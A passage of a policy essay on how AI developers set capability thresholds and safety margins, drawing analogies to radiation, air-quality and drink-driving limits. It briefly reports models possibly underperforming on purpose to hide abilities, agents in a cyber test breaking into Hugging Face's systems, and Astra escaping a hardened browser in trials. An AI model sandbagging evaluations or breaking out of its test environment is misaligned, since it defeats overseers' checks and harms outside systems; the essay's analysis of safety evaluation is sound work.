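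The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, objected in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the NRC had confirmed the science behind the linear model while weakening rules that rest on it. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, raised the worry that doses could creep up towards the limits. The NRC answered that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, and that it was relying on its remaining standards and on industry practice. The first part of that answer is hard to reconcile with a model in which every dose carries some risk. The worry seems reasonable to the extent that employers reduced doses because ALARA required it, which will be hard to measure until some of them have worked without the rule.

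### Air quality

American courts have considered whether a regulator may set a limit when it knows of no safe level. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 the agency tightened its standards for ozone and particulate matter, the fine particles in soot and smoke. It had no evidence of a concentration below which ozone was harmless, and the same seemed true of particulate matter. Trucking companies, other businesses and three states sued.

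Their argument about where to stop was a good one, because if some harm occurs at every concentration above zero, a regulator needs a reason to choose one number over a slightly lower one. In 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that the EPA's reading of the Act supplied no "intelligible principle" for the choice. Under the US Constitution, Congress must give an agency such a principle when it hands over the power to make rules. The court sent the standards back to the agency, over one judge's dissent. When the case reached the Supreme Court, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, filed a brief in which it asked the Court to strike down the provision as applied to pollutants without a threshold.

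In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to require that a law contain a "determinate criterion" for how much of a harm is too much. Justice Scalia's opinion found the EPA's discretion well within the bounds that earlier cases had allowed. Congress could tell the EPA to protect public health and leave the exact number to the agency's judgement.

The other half of the ruling fits the cut-off calculation less well. The Court held that the EPA may not consider the cost of meeting a standard when it sets one. In the calculation, cost keeps the cut-off above zero. If k were 0, the package would be worth having whenever there was any risk, so the limit for a pollutant that is harmful at every concentration would be zero. The EPA nevertheless set its limits above zero. It had to decide how much remaining harm was compatible with protecting public health,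 and it could not openly do so by comparing costs and benefits.

The businesses argued that strict standards could damage health, for example by closing industries and making workers poorer. The U.S. Supreme Court called this "unquestionably true" and pointed out that Congress had dealt with it elsewhere. Although regulators cannot consider costs when setting the limit, several other parts of the Act allow or require them to do so when deciding how, and how quickly, polluters must clean up. Emission standards for new industrial plants reflect the best method that regulators judge adequately demonstrated, taking its cost into account. Standards for new cars give manufacturers time to develop the technology.

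The case is good evidence that a fixed limit on a smoothly rising risk can be lawful and workable. It is weaker evidence that any given limit is in the right place, because the judges only had to decide who may choose the number. For AI companies, which mostly choose their own thresholds, the appeals court's complaint might be the more useful part of the case. If a company sets its threshold at "significant" help with a weapon, people can fairly ask why it did not choose a little less.

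### Drink-driving

A driver's chance of crashing rises with blood alcohol, gradually at first and then more steeply, with no sudden jump at the legal limit. American states have still used fixed limits for decades, and have changed them. *Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC Per Se Law* (2022), by the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, describes how California and Illinois lowered their limits from 0.10 to 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood and every state then adopted 0.08. Utah went further, with a limit of 0.05 that applied throughout 2019. The Independent reported a restaurant trade group's estimate that a 150-pound man could exceed that limit after two beers.

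Between 2016 and 2019, fatal crashes per mile driven in Utah fell by 19.8 percent and the death rate fell by 18.3 percent, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *NHTSA study shows impact of .05 BAC*. Nationally, fatal crashes per mile fell by only 5.6 percent. Rates also fell in neighbouring states, but by less than in Utah. NHTSA reported that more than 22 percent of Utah's drinkers said they had changed their behaviour, most often by making sure they had a sober ride home.

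The new limit may not explain the whole difference. Utah had 259 fatal crashes in 2016, and with numbers that small, chance can move the total by about 6 percent in a year. Utah was also the only state to make the change, and the publicity may have mattered as much as the limit itself. Still, the result is roughly what we would expect if risk rises smoothly with blood alcohol. Drivers between 0.05 and 0.08 were already more dangerous than sober ones, and a lower limit gave them a reason to stay off the road. The limit could work without 0.05 being the point where danger begins, though the result doesn't show that 0.05 is a better limit than 0.04.

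Opponents of the law had feared a surge in arrests. NHTSA counted 8,828 arrests for impaired driving in 2016 and 8,512 in 2019. The Independent reported that the arrest rate rose after the law took effect, possibly because the 2018 rate had been unusually low.

Drink-driving also shows why a yes-or-no rule can suit a gradual danger. Someone leaving a bar must either drive or find another way home, and they have to decide quickly, without knowing their own crash risk. A fixed alcohol limit is cruder than assessing each driver individually, but it is much easier to enforce because police can check it with a breath test.

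### What applies below the limit

In all three fields, people still have duties below the limit. Employers must keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable or, under the NRC's proposal, take specified steps as doses rise. New factories must meet emission standards even where the local air is already clean enough, and the EPA must review its air-quality standards every five years. Police don't have to prove impairment when a driver is over the alcohol limit, but drivers under it can still be prosecuted if police can show that drink had impaired them.

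Tiered AI policies have weaker counterparts to ALARA. Below a threshold, the main duty is to keep testing whether the model is still below it. This resembles the NRC's rule about monitoring workers' doses more than it resembles ALARA, because the purpose is to notice in time when a model is approaching the next threshold. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels come closer to ALARA, because they call for safeguards in proportion to the remaining risk before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. Anthropic's stated aim of "proportional protection" in 2024 also came closer, but an aim is easier to set aside than a duty, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had met this one.

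An important difference from radiation dose limits is that a capability threshold concerns what a model could do before any safeguards, while a dose is what reaches a person after all the shielding. Exceeding a dose limit is normally a violation, but a company may cross a capability threshold as long as the safeguards are ready. In this respect the threshold is more like the dose at which training or monitoring becomes compulsory. A cap on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place would be closer to a dose limit, and it belongs with the graded alternatives discussed later.

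Dose limits also apply to the total dose that a worker or a member of the public receives from all regulated sources. Most AI thresholds apply to one model at a time, so they miss the combined risk from several models, a gap that Kasirzadeh pointed out. This gap would be harder to close for AI than for radiation, because the dangers from different models may not add up on a common scale as doses do.

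Whether AI companies need something like ALARA depends largely on how gradually they can tighten their safeguards. The calculation supports acting early on screening, monitoring and vetting, which a company can tighten in small steps, but gives much less support for acting early on safeguards that work only when complete. Even for gradual measures, the NRC's experience shows that a duty to do whatever is reasonable can expand for decades if nobody defines "reasonable". The NRC responded by setting a price for each unit of risk avoided. None of the three AI companies' policies contains such a price, and no instrument measures a model's danger as a badge measures a worker's radiation dose.

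## Safety margins below each threshold

A developer that waits for proof that a model has reached a threshold may act too late. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment suggests leaving a "buffer" by starting safeguards when tests show that the dangerous ability is fairly near, before it is clearly present. This is a first reply to the objection about discrete levels, because if safeguards are already running when a model reaches the threshold, it matters little exactly where the threshold lies or whether danger rises suddenly there.

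The strength of this reply depends on the size of the safety margin, which is the distance between the trigger and the threshold. A model can cross the threshold before the safeguards are ready if the margin is too small, but too large a margin burdens people with safeguards they don't need yet.

### What a margin has to cover

A developer tests its models only now and then, so a model can pass the trigger soon after one test and keep improving until the next. Preparing safeguards takes more time, during which the company may train something stronger still. The tests are also imprecise, and they can miss abilities that someone could bring out later with better prompting or extra tools. A simple formula adds these up:

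margin = g(m + l) + zσ

Here g is the monthly growth in capability, m is the number of months between tests, and l is the lead time, the number of months needed to put safeguards in place. The last term is an allowance for error, where σ is the typical size of an error and z is a number the developer chooses according to how cautious it wants to be. If errors follow a bell curve, z = 1.64 leaves about a 5 percent chance that a test underestimates the model's capability by more than the allowance.

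Effective compute is a convenient unit for capability here, and because it grows by multiplication, it is easiest to count in doublings. Anthropic uses 9-fold yearly growth as an illustration, not a measurement. That rate equals 3.17 doublings a year, or 0.264 a month. Suppose a company tests every six months, needs three months to prepare safeguards, has a typical error of half a doubling and chooses z = 1.64. Over the nine months of testing interval and preparation, effective compute grows by 0.264 × 9 = 2.38 doublings. The error allowance adds 1.64 × 0.5 = 0.82. The margin should therefore be 3.20 doublings, which puts the trigger at about one-ninth of the effective compute at which the company expects to reach the threshold.

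| Case | Margin in doublings | Margin as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3.20 | 9.2 |
| Tests every three months instead of six | 2.40 | 5.3 |
| Lead time of nine months instead of three | 4.78 | 27.5 |
| Typical error of one doubling instead of half | 4.02 | 16.2 |
| Growth of 81-fold a year instead of 9-fold | 5.57 | 47.7 |

Lead time matters as much as the testing interval, because the formula adds the two together. A company that tests every six months but has its safeguards ready in advance needs only the 5.3-fold margin in the second row. A promise to pause has the same effect, since the company's models stop improving while it builds the safeguards.

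Growth is the hardest quantity to allow for, because its rate can change after the company has set its margin. If the pace of progress doubled, the part of the 9.2-fold margin meant to cover nine months of growth would cover only four and a half months, which is less than one testing interval.

Treating missed abilities as part of σ is a simplification, because random errors go in both directions while inadequate testing always makes a model look weaker than it is. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the company's first review of how well it had followed its own rules. Anthropic found that some models might have scored slightly higher if it had used standard techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering or taking the best of several attempts. It had also finished one set of tests three days late. It judged that these lapses posed minimal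 risk, partly because its models were still far enough from the thresholds. A margin is supposed to absorb such lapses. If a company knew that its tests usually missed half a doubling, it should add that to the allowance for random error, which would raise the margin in the example to about 13-fold.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In 2023, Anthropic was worried about overshooting a threshold, because companies train models in discrete sizes and a serious test in the middle of training takes a lot of work. It planned to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. To leave a margin, it aimed to design the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the level it was concerned about.

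Suppose that level lies at 600 units of effective compute, which puts the trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would fall just below the trigger. The next test would come at four times that amount, 396 units, and the model would then be past the trigger. It would still be below 600 by a factor of about 1.5, which is the sixfold margin divided by the fourfold gap between tests.

That is the worst case. If the trigger is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the model will on average be at twice the trigger level at the next test, with a threefold safety margin left.

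Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could safely continue while it ran the tests. At 9-fold growth a year, the extra factor of 1.5 lasts about 2.2 months. A single training run can use up that margin faster. If a run computes at a steady rate and is tested on day 60, by day 90 it will have used 1.5 times as much computation as it had at the test.

The rule included no margin for lead time, because Anthropic had promised to pause training if the trigger went off before the safeguards were ready. It also included little margin for error. Even if testing took no time, a factor of 1.5 would keep the worst-case chance of a miss to 5 percent only if Anthropic's typical error was at most about 28 percent of a model's effective compute. That accuracy is hard to believe, since Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on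 what a generative model can do.

Anthropic planned what to do if the margin failed. If a model had already passed the next level during training, the company would immediately lock down access to its weights and consider deleting them. If Anthropic found it had underestimated a model already in use, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for emergencies. If a test had triggered much too early, the company could write new tests and continue. Anthropic also considered testing at every twofold increase once models reached higher levels. With the same sixfold buffer, that would leave a threefold margin in the worst case.

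### Why Anthropic dropped the number

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, after about a year, explaining that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" it should require.

To know that a test will trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach a threshold, a company has to predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do, including on tasks that no existing model can manage. It can check the prediction only by building that model, and the margin is supposed to make building it safe.

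The unit of measurement, effective compute, was also unsettled. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic called it a fairly new concept that the company might replace, and described how to track it as an open research question. Anthropic could not express improvements from fine-tuning in that unit, so it counted them in calendar months. Outsiders also struggled to locate the triggers. In a comment on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a May 2024 post, one reader could only guess that the company's "yellow line" tests were set at least sixfold below its "red line".

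A requirement to make a positive case replaced the number. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available ways of improving finished models. The case had to leave a margin in case someone stole the model or fine-tuned it in the months after testing. Staff also had to forecast informally how much scores would rise before the next full round of testing because of further training and better testing methods. If a model was only just below a threshold, the executive responsible for the policy could limit the increase in effective compute to less than the usual fourfold until the safeguards were ready.

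For AI research, Anthropic expressed the margin in tasks. It would first check whether a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. If the model could not, Anthropic would treat this as enough to rule out the more worrying ability, automating a researcher's job. This milestone is easier to understand than a multiple of effective compute, but it still depends on a guess about how far apart the two abilities are.

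Most terms in the formula have a counterpart in these rules, but the margin no longer has a numerical value. Given how little anyone knew, leaving out the number was probably more honest, but it also made the margin harder to criticise. In 2023 an outsider could divide 6 by 4 and ask whether 1.5 was enough, but by 2025 there were no figures from which to calculate a margin.

Anthropic sets no fixed safety margin in its current policy either, and explains that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Some of the caution is now built into the thresholds themselves. The sabotage threshold applies once it is "plausible" that AI systems could carry out sabotage in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A company should reach that point well before it has a model that could definitely do this.

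### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind (2024) also used numbers in the first version of its framework, aiming to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised "an adequate safety buffer" without giving a size. A sixfold buffer like Anthropic's would have left no margin in the worst case, so Google DeepMind would have needed a larger one.

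The current version has neither number. Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations", which test for particular dangers, to estimate how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level. It also sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than each level. The alert should go off if a model might reach the level before the next full assessment, so it mainly covers growth between tests. The company does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version's added capabilities are enough to undermine the earlier case that the model's risks were acceptable.

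If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or move its alert thresholds. This flexibility is an advantage over a fixed multiple, which becomes too small when growth accelerates. The company can also move an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if the risk looks acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable if the alert was set too low, but a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to conclude that it was.

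An alert commits Google DeepMind to less than Anthropic's 2023 trigger did. The company must analyse the risk and draw up a response plan, which will usually include safeguards. But under the framework, a model that has not reached any Tracked or Critical Capability Level is still acceptable to develop and release. The formal requirement for safeguards therefore still begins at the level, and the alert mainly gives the company time to prepare. In practice, the company may apply safeguards sooner. In a post about the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it does so before models reach the critical levels, as part of its standard approach.

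Google DeepMind also recognises that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to bring out a model's abilities, so it wants the tests to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into that than it does. It may therefore use the speed of its own research as evidence of what a model can do, an option it doesn't have for weapons.

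### Whether a margin only moves the step

A safety margin changes how much risk people face before safeguards increase, but the increase is still abrupt. It happens at the trigger instead of at the threshold, and a model slightly below the trigger still gets none of the new safeguards.

Suppose risk is proportional to effective compute raised to some power a. If a is 1, doubling effective compute doubles the risk, and if a is 2, doubling it quadruples the risk. If the trigger is set at one-sixth of the threshold's effective compute, the risk at the trigger is the risk at the threshold divided by 6^a.

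| Slope a | Risk at a trigger set sixfold below the threshold | Margin needed to cut risk at the trigger to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% of the risk at the threshold (divided by 2.4) | 100-fold |
| 1 | 17% (divided by 6) | 10-fold |
| 2 | 2.8% (divided by 36) | 3.2-fold |

A developer that wants to size its margin this way needs to know how steep the risk curve is, but the curve doesn't need a jump in it. If risk rose in steps and was flat up to the threshold, the calculation would be pointless, because lowering the trigger would not reduce the risk at the trigger. The margin would only help to avoid overshooting. Sizing a margin this way is hard in practice because neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind gives an estimate of a in its policy, and the right-hand column runs from about 3 to 100.

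The threshold's exact place does matter somewhat, because a company measures its safety margin from it. Suppose Anthropic had put the level of concern at 600 units when it should have been 300. The trigger would be at 100, and in the worst case the model would reach nearly 400 before the next test, about a third above the correct threshold. The sixfold buffer would be enough only if the threshold was too high by a factor of no more than 1.5 and nothing else went wrong.

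How much an overshoot matters depends on the shape of the risk curve. With smooth risk, a model that overshoots by a third carries 33 percent more risk if a is 1 and 78 percent more if a is 2. On the staircase in the first section, it would carry ten times as much. Someone who expects sudden jumps therefore has a stronger reason to want a wide margin than someone who thinks the curve is smooth and gentle. But a smooth, very steep curve can also justify a wide margin, so we can't tell from a company's worry about overshooting whether it expects sudden jumps or a smooth curve.

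If risk is smooth, the trigger is the real cut-off, and the threshold mostly helps decide where to put the trigger. Under the cut-off rule from the previous section, if everyone knew exactly where the best starting point was, starting earlier would waste money. The margin makes sense because they don't know, and because starting late can be worse than starting early, as in that section's example.

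### When the tests miss an ability

Every margin depends on a warning coming in time. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that AI companies have no good reason to assume it will. They examined five companies' frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, though the series presents its writers' own views.

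Collman and colleagues mainly argue that a test shows only the least a model can do, and they accuse several companies of treating this lower limit as an upper one. They add that highly capable models will probably be able to underperform on purpose. That would undermine the error allowance in the formula, which assumes that errors are about the same size for every model. If stronger models are better at hiding what they can do, the errors will be largest when the margin matters most.

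They also doubt that anyone knows how often to test. OpenAI's original framework called for testing whenever effective compute more than doubled. Collman and colleagues object that OpenAI apparently hoped a 1.5-fold increase would never unlock something dangerous, but could not know this. If abilities can jump like that, g is not a steady rate and no fixed multiple is certain to be enough, even if harm rises smoothly with ability.

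A margin also covers only the dangers that a company has thought of. Abilities tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a known threshold may also have crossed an unlisted one. Collman and colleagues want companies to account for this by publishing estimates of the total risk, how reliable their safeguards are, how often tests miss dangerous abilities and how much remaining risk they would accept. They found no process for producing such probabilities in any of the five frameworks. They write that NASA, by comparison, frequently publishes both its estimated chances of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

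The charge of overconfidence is partly unfair. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that it could not put an upper limit on a model's abilities, and it planned what to do if it found that it had underestimated one. Its 2025 policy required tests on versions of a model without the safety training that might hide dangerous abilities. In 2024, Karnofsky conceded that it would probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model had crossed a threshold. He also thought the approach was unlikely to be cautious enough for some people who believe the risks are huge and imminent.

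The best answer to the criticism is the rule that Anthropic adopted when it dropped the sixfold figure. Under such a rule, a company has to bring in safeguards whenever it cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold, so worse tests should lead to earlier action. The formula also requires a larger margin when the typical error is larger. If the company in the example admitted that its typical error was two doublings instead of half a doubling, its margin would grow from about 9-fold to about 50-fold, and it would probably have to act at once.

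But that answer covers only the doubts a company recognises. If a model hid an ability well, or posed a danger nobody had imagined, the company could sincerely conclude that it was far from any threshold. Karnofsky's partial reply is that many different threats call for similar safeguards. Strong security for a model's weights, for example, could help against dangers no one has listed. This reply seems more convincing for theft and misuse than for a model that works against its own developer.

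Collman and colleagues make a stronger case when they ask for numbers. The z a company chooses determines its chance of missing a threshold. With a 5 percent chance of a miss at each of ten thresholds, the chance of at least one miss is about 40 percent, if the misses are independent. Cutting the chance to 0.1 percent per threshold would require z = 3.09 and a margin of about 15-fold in the example, assuming errors follow a bell curve. Anthropic may have been right that it could not support a precise figure, but it could still have published a rough one with a wide range.

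How much this matters depends on how bad a single miss would be. Collman and colleagues think that with superintelligent AI, addressing almost all catastrophic threats would still mean losing. Someone who expects a miss to cause serious but recoverable harm can reasonably accept a margin that sometimes fails, as long as the company learns from the failures.

Making safeguards rise smoothly would not solve the problem, because a company would still need tests to decide how much protection each model needs. Suppose its tests underestimate a model's effective compute by a factor of four. Under a smooth policy, the model would get the protection suited to one with a quarter of its effective compute. Under a tiered policy, it would get the right protection if the true and estimated levels fell in the same tier, but would lack a whole package of safeguards if they didn't.

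## Acting before a threshold is confirmed

Choosing a safety margin means guessing how far ahead of the danger a warning will come. A second reply to the objection about discrete levels avoids that guess. A developer can bring in the next tier of safeguards once it can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold, even if it cannot show that the model has. The start date then depends on the evidence that a model is below the threshold. That evidence can weaken gradually from one model to the next, so the rule can work even if risk doesn't rise in jumps. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly acted on thresholds without having shown that any model had reached them.

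### Two burdens of proof

When tests don't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer's response depends on the burden of proof. A developer that must show danger before adding safeguards carries on as before, while one that must show safety to avoid adding them has to add them.

The formula for safety margins shows roughly how much this matters. Let T be the threshold, measured in doublings of effective compute, and let σ again be the typical error of the tests and z the developer's degree of caution. A developer that must show safety acts when its estimate reaches T − zσ, while one that must show danger waits until the estimate reaches T + zσ. Their triggers are 2zσ apart, even though they use the same threshold and tests. The table uses a z of 1.64 and Anthropic's illustrative growth rate of 9-fold a year.

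| Typical error of the tests | Distance between the two triggers | Time models take to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a doubling | 1.8-fold | 3 months |
| Half a doubling | 3.1-fold | 6 months |
| One doubling | 9.7-fold | 12 months |
| Two doublings | 94-fold | 25 months |

Poor tests delay action if a developer has to act only once danger has been shown, and they make it act earlier if it has to act until safety has been shown. The choice between these burdens of proof hardly matters when tests are good, but it can matter more than the choice of threshold when they are bad.

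### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not concluded that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. In one of its studies, small groups of people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The result is worrying, but someone with a good plan would still have to do much more to produce a working weapon.

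Anthropic had already planned much of the package. In October 2024 it published a non-binding outline with four layers of protection against misuse: controls on who gets access, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers in real time), slower monitoring that examines suspicious exchanges more closely, and a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks. The outline also listed measures to protect the model weights, such as requiring several people to approve access.

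Anthropic later learned more about the safeguards than about Opus 4, including that switching them on early had not prevented gaps in them. In February 2026 it reported that it had been able to run them on its own at reasonable cost. In August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, the company disclosed that it had missed a gap in its classifiers that lasted eleven months. It also retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low".

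By September 2026 Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon (*System Card*, 2026). This doesn't settle whether Opus 4 could have done so sixteen months earlier. But if the ability grew smoothly in between, a company that waited for proof before strengthening its safeguards would have released several models that gave real help under the older, weaker ones.

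### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months after Anthropic. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse websites and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry and applied the matching safeguards. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model met its definition of High, which was that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

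OpenAI had begun preparing before the decision. In June, as its models approached the threshold, it outlined plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing and consult outside experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-5, in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as High too, again without definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

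OpenAI then took the same approach to cybersecurity. It wrote that it was planning and testing "as though each new model could reach" High. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

### What laboratory trials found

The natural way to resolve this uncertainty is to run a version of the experiment in Karnofsky's example, with novices, real equipment and a harmless stand-in for the weapon. Researchers call this a wet-lab trial, because participants handle live cells and liquids instead of answering questions on a screen. Anthropic supported an extensive one, but reported in February 2026 that the results were still ambiguous.

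*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a large trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks, and about four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) did so, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

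The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although the previous result, taken alone, suggests that the models were no help. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered novices or more than doubled their chances of success.

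A model's effect is hard to detect partly because so few novices succeed at all. Suppose 6 percent of people can finish the work with the internet alone, and access to a model would double that to 12 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many participants as this trial had. A company that cares about smaller effects would need even more.

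These trials are also slow, because researchers must recruit people, give them weeks at the bench and then analyse the results. About eight months passed between the start of this trial and its publication in February 2026. At 9-fold growth a year, effective compute would rise about 4.3-fold in that time, slightly more than the fourfold increase after which Anthropic's first policy called for a new round of tests. Anthropic said its own evidence remained ambiguous mainly because more powerful models are available by the time a study ends. A reassuring result would then apply to a model that people were already replacing, though a worrying one would stay relevant for longer, since a stronger successor would probably help novices at least as much.

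Karnofsky's idea of having a human expert play the part of a future model would avoid the delay, because the results wouldn't go out of date when a particular model did. Researchers would still need to work out how closely each new model resembled the expert, so a milder form of the same problem would remain.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity", where tests can no longer show that risk is low but do not show that it is high. In the notation above, the zone runs from T − zσ to T + zσ. A developer that must act unless it can show that risk is low has to act at the bottom of the zone, while one that must act only once risk is shown to be high can wait until the top.

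Anthropic used biology as its example in February 2026. Its models knew enough to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high, either. Anthropic kept its safeguards on while the question was unresolved.

By then its models had been in the zone for at least nine months. If models improved steadily at the illustrative growth rate, nine months there would imply a typical error of at least 0.7 doublings. That figure only illustrates the width of the zone, since nobody has measured dangerous biological ability in doublings. It also treats the errors as random, though much of the trouble in biology is that the quick tests differ from the dangerous task.

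A developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold can resolve the uncertainty by gathering better evidence about that model. Otherwise it has to wait until models become so capable that even rough tests give a clear result. In biology, better evidence is expensive, slow and sometimes too dangerous to collect, but it can be easier to get in other fields.

### OpenAI's Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general instruction. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests.

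OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for dangerous actions, including during training.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The threshold does not fully explain the slowdown, which OpenAI attributed both to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in which agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in,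 in which Astra was not involved. The extra monitoring of Astra is more clearly linked to the threshold, because OpenAI added it once it had decided that the model might be Critical.

OpenAI applies a similar burden of proof to individual alerts from the new monitoring system. If an alert reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

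OpenAI then gathered better evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold.

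The suspicion was therefore correct, and it took 25 days to confirm. Testers could run Astra against real software in a closed environment and see directly whether it broke in, so they were measuring almost exactly the ability that the threshold describes. Nobody can directly test whether a model could help cause a pandemic. The direct test for cyberattacks kept the zone of ambiguity narrow, and it would have done so whether the risk rises smoothly or in jumps.

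By the time it made the designation, OpenAI believed that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August and planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers at first. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The outer layers of protection would have to block the 8.5 percent that Astra did not refuse.

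### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic took some precautions well before it said it had reached its threshold for automated research. Under the 2025 version of its policy, once a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but said that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report it published for Opus 4.6 was close to what the threshold would have required.

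Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low in its February risk report. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating.

Anthropic also reworded the threshold while its models were approaching it. The February rewrite of the policy referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the growth of AI capabilities overall, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observed that the company's thresholds had gone from simple statements to more detailed ones. Detail makes a threshold easier to check, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether rewording it this late has also changed the threshold itself.

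Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR had seen a private version of the risk report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

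At Anthropic's illustrative growth rate, effective compute would grow about 76-fold a year at 1.97 times the usual pace and 81-fold at double the pace. That difference is unlikely to separate safe progress from dangerous progress, and probably no one can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2 percent. A policy that waited for proof that the pace had doubled would make a great deal depend on that difference.

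On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as Zinner quotes the filing, rather than on what it had observed from current models. On 9 November, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

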